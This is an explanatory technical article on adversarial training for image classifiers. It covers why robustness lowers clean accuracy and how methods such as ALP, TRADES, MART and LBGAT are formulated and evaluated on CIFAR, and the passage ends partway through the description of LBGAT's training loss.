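# Regularisation that reduces the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training: LBGAT, HAT, UIAT and related methods

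## Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network misclassifies. The network learns from attacked versions of the training images instead of the originals. It then withstands many attacks that defeat an ordinary network, but it makes more mistakes on unaltered images. From about 2020, researchers proposed methods such as LBGAT, HAT and UIAT, which add a term to the adversarial training loss (the quantity that training minimises) to recover some of the lost accuracy.

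A network's clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the percentage of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly after a specified attack.

Most of the experiments use two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. The usual networks are ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and shortcut connections that carry a signal past groups of layers, and WideResNets, which have the same design but many more channels per layer. WideResNet-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and ten times the basic width.

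### Logits, losses and margins

For an image $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, and picks the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. The cross-entropy here is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is.

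Cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the correct class. To compare two whole sets of probabilities, such as a network's outputs for a clean image and for its attacked copy, many methods use the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 in one order and 0.51 in the other, so the order in which a loss compares two outputs affects what the network learns.

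The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. The margin is the distance from an input to that boundary in a given direction. An attacker succeeds by finding a direction in which the margin is shorter than the largest allowed change to the input.

### The min-max objective and PGD

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, defines a successful attack on an input $x$ as a change $\delta$ that lies in an allowed set and makes the network's top class for $x + \delta$ wrong. For CIFAR images, the allowed set usually contains every $\delta$ that changes no colour value by more than a perturbation limit $\epsilon$ of 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Some papers round this to 0.031. The limit is small enough that the true label should stay the same for every image within it.

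Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack: for each image, find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training: adjust the weights so that even this worst loss is small. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the update

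$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right)$$

On CIFAR-10, the attack used seven steps of size $\alpha = 2$ and could change each colour value by at most 8. It starts at a random point within this limit. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 in the original image and the random start moves it to 125. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeping the weights fixed, and uses only its sign. If a higher red value would raise the loss, the value increases by 2 to 127. A second step in the same direction would take it to 129, which is 9 away from the original, so the projection $\Pi$ sets it back to 128. Each step updates every colour value in the image simultaneously. After the last step, the training algorithm updates the weights using the attacked image and its correct label.

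Using seven small steps instead of one large step matters because, at this limit, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack overfitted to it and showed no robustness to PGD.

The plain form of this objective has no term for the loss on the clean image, which serves only as the centre of the region that the attack searches. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced LBGAT, reports that a WideResNet-34-10 had 95.80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after normal training and 86.82% after plain adversarial training. This is an increase from 420 to 1,318 errors on 10,000 test images. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 0.031 rose from 0% to 52.87%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by about twice as much, from 78.76% to 60.90%, and robust accuracy reached 27.46%.

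Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still list the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as one of the two longstanding defects of adversarial training. The other is the amount of computation it needs.

### Why accuracy under PGD alone is too high

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might fool the network on some of those images. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

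Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures of PGD to two causes. One is the fixed step size, because the loss soon stops rising and further steps add little. The other is the cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the image is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

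When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the whole expression approaches 0. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any prediction. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even though adversarial examples still exist. This is a form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein found it in a published CIFAR-10 defence that kept 79.67% accuracy under a PGD-type attack on the cross-entropy but only 40.22% under their full test. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

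Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that starts with a step size of twice the limit and halves it when progress stalls;
- APGD-DLR, the same procedure with a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits, which rescaling cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
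- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

RobustBench runs AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as robust if none of them breaks it. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of them. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

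The correction is smaller for sound adversarially trained networks. AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 47.04% to 44.04%. Cui and colleagues measured TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that ties clean and adversarial predictions together, at 56.61% under 20-step PGD and 52.64% under AutoAttack. That four-point gap is larger than the difference between many competing methods, so a ranking under PGD may not hold under AutoAttack. AutoAttack itself gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It was proposed as a minimum requirement, and RobustBench also records results from attacks tailored to a particular defence.

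### Explanations of the lost accuracy

The oldest explanation is that robust classification needs a more complicated decision boundary. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the squares of allowed perturbations around them. The boundary then has to bend to keep every square on the correct side, and Mądry and colleagues argued that this takes a larger network. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one class for every image. A boundary with many bends may also generalise less well to new images. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Alignment* that researchers still widely blame these more complicated boundaries for the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. If they are right, and if some of the bending adds no robustness, a loss function that encourages less bending should recover clean accuracy while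 reducing robustness only slightly.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more pessimistic account, in which the loss of accuracy comes from the data. It constructs a two-class problem with labels $y = \pm 1$. One feature equals the label with probability 0.95, and an attacker limited to small changes cannot flip it. A large number $d$ of other features each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is tiny. Each of these is almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time once $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who may shift every feature by $2\eta$ can move all their means from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that the average predicts the wrong class.

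This applies to every classifier. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like a clean input from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that labels one correctly must mislabel the other. Such clean inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of them, so it labels at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs correctly. Since the strong feature is correct 95% of the time, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. In general, clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ limits robust accuracy to $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$, where $p$ is the probability that the strong feature is correct. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

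In the toy problem, more data would not help, and a better loss could only give a different balance of accuracy and robustness within the same limit. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) likewise derives a trade-off that comes entirely from non-robust features, and leaves open how to find the harmful ones and what could replace them without a loss of accuracy. The weak point of the argument is that photographs may not closely resemble the toy problem. People recognise objects robustly, which suggests that robust and accurate classifiers exist. Tsipras and colleagues answered that humans score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use non-robust features that people ignore.

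In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) assumed that a perfect robust classifier exists and showed that training on a finite sample can still fail to find it. Their example is a linear regression with three weights, in which the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the first two true weights are 1 and 0, and the training data determine only the third. The learner sets the first two to 0, so only the first is wrong. If the training data also include a correctly labelled point that determines only the sum of the first two weights, the learner sets both to 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is wrong. If the variance of the inputs is more than three times as large along the second direction as along the first, the total error on ordinary inputs rises, even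 though every label is correct.

On this account the trade-off should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did shrink with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a seemingly contrary result, that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when samples were few, notably on handwritten digits, but harmed it as data increased. The two findings can both hold if the gap first widens and then closes as data increases, as it does for a weak attacker in a theoretical result by Min and colleagues that Raghunathan and colleagues cite.

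The remedy that follows from this is robust self-training, which resembles the regularisers proposed later. A normally trained network labels extra unlabelled images, and the robust network trains on these and the original data, which pulls its predictions towards those of the normal network. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), had found that this mostly removed the trade-off in a toy problem. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression it never raises the error on clean inputs, given unlimited unlabelled data. With 500,000 extra images, the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. Because both rose, plain adversarial training had not reached any limit imposed by the data. But a normally trained network that used the same extra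 images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so more than half of the original gap in clean accuracy remained. The results also do not establish that copying a normal network's outputs helps as much without new images.

Yang and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), attribute the trade-off to the networks' lack of smoothness. They measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets and found them far larger than the usual perturbation limits. If any two classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image stays correct under every change smaller than $r$. Its scores are also locally Lipschitz, meaning that they cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because its normal distributions overlap. In these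 image datasets, the distances between classes do not force a trade-off, so a loss that produces smoother networks while keeping the classes separate could in principle remove it. But the proof does not provide such a loss. Its classifier measures distances to every image that a class could contain, and a training set holds only a sample of them.

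## Tying clean and adversarial outputs together: logit pairing and TRADES

Plain adversarial training compares a network's output for an attacked image with the correct label, but not with its output for the original image. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP, 2018) and TRADES (2019) add this comparison. ALP penalises the distance between the two sets of logits, and TRADES the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Several later methods, including LBGAT and HAT, add to one of these losses or replace part of it.

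### Adversarial logit pairing

Ordinary adversarial training gives a photograph of a dog and its attacked copy the same label, but nothing in the loss marks the copy as closer to that photograph than to any other dog. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added this information as a penalty. They trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images and minimised

$$J(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| z(x_i) - z(x_i') \right\|_2^2$$

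Here $J$ is the usual cross-entropy on the mixture, $m$ is the number of image pairs in a batch, $z(x_i)$ and $z(x_i')$ are the logits for an image and its attacked copy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 for the clean image and 2, 3 and 1 for the attacked one, the squared distance is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. Adding 1 to every logit of one output changes this distance but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ALP restricts more than the predicted probabilities.

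Kannan and colleagues also tried two penalties that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. To their surprise, both seemed to make networks robust on small datasets.

Their main claim was about ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, on which earlier defences had failed against multi-step attacks. With perturbations limited to 16/255, they reported 27.9% robust accuracy for ALP, against 3.9% for adversarial training on the same mixture without the penalty. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that the attacker must make the network predict a particular wrong class.

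### How the ImageNet claim failed

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps and the same perturbation limit of 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

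Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the attack does not directly refute the 27.9% figure. However, that figure was measured with attacks of ten steps or fewer, and the result on the released model shows that such attacks can provide very little evidence of robustness.

The cause was gradient masking, in a different form from the vanishing gradients described earlier. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images and found that ALP sometimes made it bumpier, with a dip close to the original image. PGD can then stall on a low bump even though other points within the limit have a much higher loss and a wrong prediction. The attack needed more steps to succeed on the ALP network than on an ordinary one, but both networks ended up with almost no robust accuracy.

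Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three penalties with longer attacks, larger steps and many random starting points. They used a second released ALP model, trained for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. Its accuracy was 31.8% under ten steps of PGD, 10.0% under 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when the attack could restart 100 times. On CIFAR-10, also with a limit of 16/255, accuracy fell from 27.0% to 1.7% with logit squeezing and from 2.8% to zero with clean logit pairing.

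ALP held up better when the network also learned to classify attacked images. On CIFAR-10, adding ALP to training on half clean and half attacked images raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5%. When all the training images were attacked, ALP lowered this accuracy slightly, from 6.7% to 6.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, again with all training images attacked, ALP raised it from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gains were real, since a distorted loss surface could also have produced them.

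A penalty on the difference between clean and adversarial outputs is especially prone to this failure because a network can reduce it in two ways. The network can become robust, giving similar outputs throughout the allowed region, or it can develop a loss surface on which the training attack stalls at points where the outputs happen to be similar. In both cases, the penalty is small and a weak test attack does little damage.

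### TRADES splits the robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at a similar penalty by taking the robust error apart. A network makes a robust error on an image if at least one allowed change leads to a wrong prediction. Leaving the image alone is one of the allowed changes, so every image that the network misclassifies in its original form counts as a robust error. The remaining robust errors are images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. No image belongs to both groups, which gives

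$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural error, or 100% minus the clean accuracy, and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the boundary error. The TRADES network that Cui and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 52.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its natural error was therefore 15.08% and its measured boundary error 32.28%, for a total of 47.36%. Most of its errors under attack were on images that it classified correctly without the attack.

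Both errors are counts of mistakes. A tiny adjustment of the weights usually leaves a count unchanged, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that gradient descent can minimise and that is never smaller than the error. They found one for problems with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, where the network computes a single score $f(x)$ and its sign is the prediction:

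$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R_{\text{nat}}^* \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\!\left(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*\right) + \mathbb{E} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)\,f(x')}{\lambda}\right)$$

The function $\phi$ is a loss used in place of counting mistakes, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-a)$. It is never negative and is at least 1 when its input is zero or below. $R_\phi(f)$ is the average of $\phi(y f(x))$ on clean inputs, and the stars mark the lowest values any classifier could reach. $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into the largest excess error possible at that loss. For the hinge loss, $\psi^{-1}$ is the identity function.

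By an older theorem about such losses, the first term on the right bounds the natural error. The second bounds the boundary error. If an allowed change flips the prediction, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, so their product is negative and $\phi$ is at least 1. The average of $\phi$ is therefore at least the share of inputs whose prediction an attacker can flip. This second term does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

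### What the bound does not guarantee

If the right-hand side is small over the whole data distribution, the robust error is close to the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight in the worst case, meaning that some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to it. The proof does not establish how tight the bound is for photographs. They tested the bound on an easy task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s with perturbations limited to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robust error was between 0.57% and 0.66%, and the bound was about twice as high.

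The loss used for CIFAR-10 is further from the theorem. For several classes, with $p(x)$ for the network's probabilities, its usual form is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big) \right]$$

Zhang and colleagues described the extension to multiple classes as a heuristic. They dropped $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and moved $\lambda$ out of $\phi$, so that $\beta = 1/\lambda$ multiplies the whole second term. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the loss computed in training can be lower than the true loss.

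The KL divergence also lacks the property the proof depends on, which is that a flipped prediction adds at least 1 to the loss. If an attack moves a two-class prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted class flips, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, later derived a bound for any number of classes. Their bound also counts mistakes, and they replaced the counts with the KL divergence and other smooth functions before training. A low TRADES loss therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, which has to be tested with attacks.

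Like the ALP loss that Engstrom and colleagues examined, TRADES adds a matching term to the cross-entropy on clean images. In practice, the two differ mainly in how they choose the attacked image. ALP searches for an image with a high classification loss, then penalises the difference between its logits and those of the clean image. TRADES searches for the image whose predictions have the largest KL divergence from the clean predictions, then trains the model to reduce it. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so TRADES adds a little random noise before starting the search.

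### What the TRADES weight does

Take an image of the first of three classes. The network's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for the attacked one, so the attack succeeds. The cross-entropy on the clean image is $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$. The KL divergence is

$$0.7 \log\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.39 - 0.18 + 0 = 0.21$$

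With $\beta = 6$, the total loss is $0.36 + 6 \times 0.21$, or about 1.61 before rounding the parts. The KL term supplies more than three quarters of it. With $\beta = 1$, the total is 0.57 and most of it comes from the cross-entropy. (Some papers put the adversarial prediction first, which would make the divergence 0.23 here.)

Different weights might instead give (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.46, 0.44, 0.1) for the attacked one. The correct class then has a lower probability on the clean image, but the attack fails. The cross-entropy rises to 0.69 and the KL divergence falls to 0.004. With $\beta = 1$ the total is 0.70, higher than the first network's 0.57. With $\beta = 6$ it is 0.71, far lower than the first network's 1.61. The two networks have equal totals at a $\beta$ of about 1.6. Above that value, training favours the less confident outputs, and on harder images the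 same reduction in confidence can mean that the correct class is no longer the most probable.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the extremes with inputs on a line, where the correct class alternates between intervals as wide as the perturbation limit. A classifier that matches these intervals makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can flip every prediction. A classifier that always predicts the positive class is wrong half the time, and attacks cannot increase its error rate. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as $\beta$ approaches zero and towards the second as $\beta$ grows without limit.

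On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 with ten values of $\beta$ and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a limit of 0.031. Six of the results are:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Further along the curve, each gain in robustness requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. The network gains about 6.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses between 0.1 and 0.2, but less than half a point between 3 and 5.

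### Why a new method has to beat the whole curve

Cui and colleagues evaluate a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the same limit, at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 6$. The higher weight lowers clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% (3.72 points) and raises robust accuracy from 48.11% to 52.64% (4.53 points). The trade-off is less favourable on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy falls by 5.87 points and robust accuracy rises by 4.63.

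Papers usually compare a new method with TRADES at $\beta = 6$, but lowering $\beta$ also raises clean accuracy and reduces robustness. A hypothetical method with 87.0% clean and 50.0% robust accuracy would gain two points of clean accuracy over TRADES at $\beta = 6$ for a moderate loss of robustness. Lowering $\beta$ should do at least as well with no extra computation, because a straight line between the two measured TRADES points passes through 50.1% robust accuracy at 87.0% clean accuracy.

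Even the straight line is probably too low a baseline, because in the ResNet-18 results $\beta = 2$ lies 1.5 points above the line between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$. To show an improved trade-off, a method needs higher robust accuracy than TRADES at the same clean accuracy, or higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. Beating TRADES at $\beta = 6$ on both measures is enough, but a gain on one and a loss on the other is not.

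The curve also moves with the training recipe. Yang and colleagues trained TRADES on the same architecture and obtained 85.86% clean accuracy and 54.31% under AutoAttack, both higher than for the network Cui and colleagues tested. Moving along a single curve cannot raise both figures. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists differences in recipe between the TRADES code and a later implementation of plain adversarial training, including the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the random start of the attack, and the mode in which the network normalises its internal signals during the attack.

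Such details can account for much of a reported gain. Zhang and colleagues originally found that TRADES scored 9.6 points higher than the earlier network of Mądry and colleagues under 20-step PGD. When Yang and colleagues trained both methods themselves, TRADES led by only 0.33 points under AutoAttack (54.31% against 53.98%), and plain adversarial training had 1.16 points more clean accuracy. This suggests that most of the original lead did not come from the KL term, and that a new method should also be compared with well-tuned plain adversarial training.

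### Gradient masking in TRADES

TRADES at $\beta = 6$ keeps most of its measured robustness under AutoAttack, whereas the released ALP models did not keep most of theirs under longer attacks. TRADES is less dependable at lower values of $\beta$. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. With $\beta = 3$, one run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

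Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut the second network's accuracy to 12.2%. An attack that uses gradients should normally lower accuracy more than a random search does, so the reverse is a sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256, all ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at $\beta = 1$, seven of ten at $\beta = 3$, and none at $\beta = 6$. On CIFAR-10, one run in six was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none at the higher weights.

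Li and colleagues traced the fault to the KL term. In the unstable run they examined in detail, the gradient of this term spiked when the instability began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy stayed fairly steady. In some epochs the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Some runs later recovered on their own. Li and colleagues could also repair a run by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever the attack stopped converging properly. This raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the level of the stable runs.

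The effect depends on the training set-up. The WideResNet that Cui and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 at $\beta = 1$ was only three points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. But TRADES has its highest clean accuracy at low weights, so these matter most to anyone trying to recover clean accuracy. At those weights, a PGD score can make a method appear to avoid the trade-off when it has only stopped PGD from working.

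Masking can also occur without a penalty that matches outputs. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained against a one-step attack, whose accuracy under that attack can exceed their clean accuracy while their accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. The history of ALP is a strong reason to test a logit-matching term with a gradient-free attack, with PGD using many more steps and restarts than in training, and over several random seeds.

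### MART

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) changes TRADES so that the KL term counts for more on images that the network classifies badly. Its method, MART, multiplies the term by $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class for the clean image. MART also applies the classification loss to the attacked image instead of the clean one and adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class. Yang and colleagues object that this weighting of the KL term does not follow from any bound on the robust error. Their own method makes the weight proportional to $1 - p_y(x')$, where $x'$ is the attacked image, so the term counts for more on images that are vulnerable to attack. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, MART was more accurate than TRADES under 20-step PGD (57.84% against 56.79%)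 but less accurate under AutoAttack (51.84% against 54.31%), and its clean accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

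## LBGAT: copying the logits of a network trained on clean images

ALP and TRADES compare two outputs of the same network. Adversarial training has already reduced that network's clean accuracy to some extent, so its output for the original image is an imperfect target. Cui and colleagues presented Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT) at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2021. LBGAT takes the target from a second network trained only on unmodified images. The robust network learns to produce the same logits for an attacked image as this clean network produces for the original. After training, the clean network is no longer needed.

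Knowledge distillation trains one network to copy another's outputs, usually to compress a large network into a small one. An earlier method, adversarially robust distillation, copied a large network that had been adversarially trained. The clean network in LBGAT is not robust, so only its classification of ordinary images is worth copying.

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, which also makes a robust network imitate a normal one, but with 500,000 additional images. LBGAT uses only the standard training set, so its results can indicate whether imitation helps without extra data.

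### BGAT, the version with a fixed clean network

In the simpler version, Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (BGAT), the clean network is trained first and its weights then stay fixed. The robust network starts from random weights and minimises

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( r_i(x') - c_i(x) \big)^2 \right]$$

Here $r_i(x')$ is the robust network's logit for class $i$ on the attacked image $x'$, $c_i(x)$ is the clean network's logit for the same class on the original image, and $\theta$ is the robust network's weights. PGD produces $x'$ in ten steps of 0.007 with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

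This loss contains no cross-entropy for the robust network, so the correct label affects that network's training only indirectly, through the attack and what the clean network has learned. If the clean network misclassifies a training image, the robust network learns to copy the mistake. Park et al. (2024), in *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, object more generally that earlier work often ignored whether a network classified an image correctly before the attack. They add that adversarial examples made from misclassified images can worsen overfitting. A well-trained clean network makes few mistakes on its own training images, which limits this problem in BGAT.

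### What the clean logits add to the label

Suppose an image shows a dog and the classes are dog, cat and truck. The clean network's logits for the original image are 4.0, 2.5 and −1.0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.813, 0.181 and 0.005, so cat is a far more plausible alternative than truck. For the attacked image, the robust network's logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5, with probabilities of 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307. It still predicts dog, but it now gives truck a higher probability than cat.

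The table shows the direction in which each of three losses would move the robust network's logits. Each entry is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that logit, so a positive number means gradient descent raises the logit.

| | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network's logits, original image | 4.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Robust network's logits, attacked image | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
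| Cross-entropy with the label "dog" | +0.49 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Squared error against the clean logits | +1.33 | +1.00 | −1.67 |
| KL divergence from the clean probabilities | +0.31 | −0.005 | −0.30 |

All three losses raise the dog logit and lower the truck logit, but their effects on the cat logit differ. Cross-entropy lowers it, because it lowers the logit of every wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability, however much the class resembles a dog. The squared error raises it, because the cat logit is 2.5 in the clean network and only 1.0 in the robust network. The KL divergence leaves it almost unchanged, because the two networks already give cat nearly the same probability.

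The squared error also stops raising the dog logit once it reaches its target of 4.0, whereas the cross-entropy keeps falling as long as the dog logit grows relative to the others.

The squared error penalises differences on unlikely classes much more than the KL divergence does. If the robust network matched the clean one on dog and cat but gave truck a logit of −5 instead of −1, the KL divergence would be only about 0.02, because both networks give truck a tiny probability. The squared error, averaged over the three classes, would be 16/3, or about 5.3. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, most of them implausible for any given image, so squared error forces the robust network to reproduce a lot of detail that hardly affects the probabilities.

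Some of this detail cannot matter at all. As with ALP, the squared error changes when a constant is added to every logit. In the example it is $(4 + 2.25 + 6.25)/3 = 4.17$, and the KL divergence is 0.36. Raising all three robust logits by 3 leaves the probabilities and the KL divergence as they were, but the squared error rises to 11.17. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two networks' logits for class $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference, then

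$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (d_i - \bar d)^2 + K \bar d^{\,2}$$

The first sum on the right measures how much the two networks differ in the gaps between their class logits. The last term measures only a shift common to all the logits, which does not affect any prediction. It makes up 0.33 of the original total of 12.5, and 21.33 of the total of 33.5 after the shift.

### How LBGAT trains the two networks together

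The logits that serve best on clean images may be hard for a robust network to reproduce under attack. LBGAT therefore trains both networks at once, so that the clean network can adapt. With $\theta_c$ for the clean network's weights and $p^c_y(x)$ for the probability it gives the correct class, the loss is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\theta_c} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( r_i(x') - c_i(x) \big)^2 - \gamma \log p^c_y(x) \right]$$

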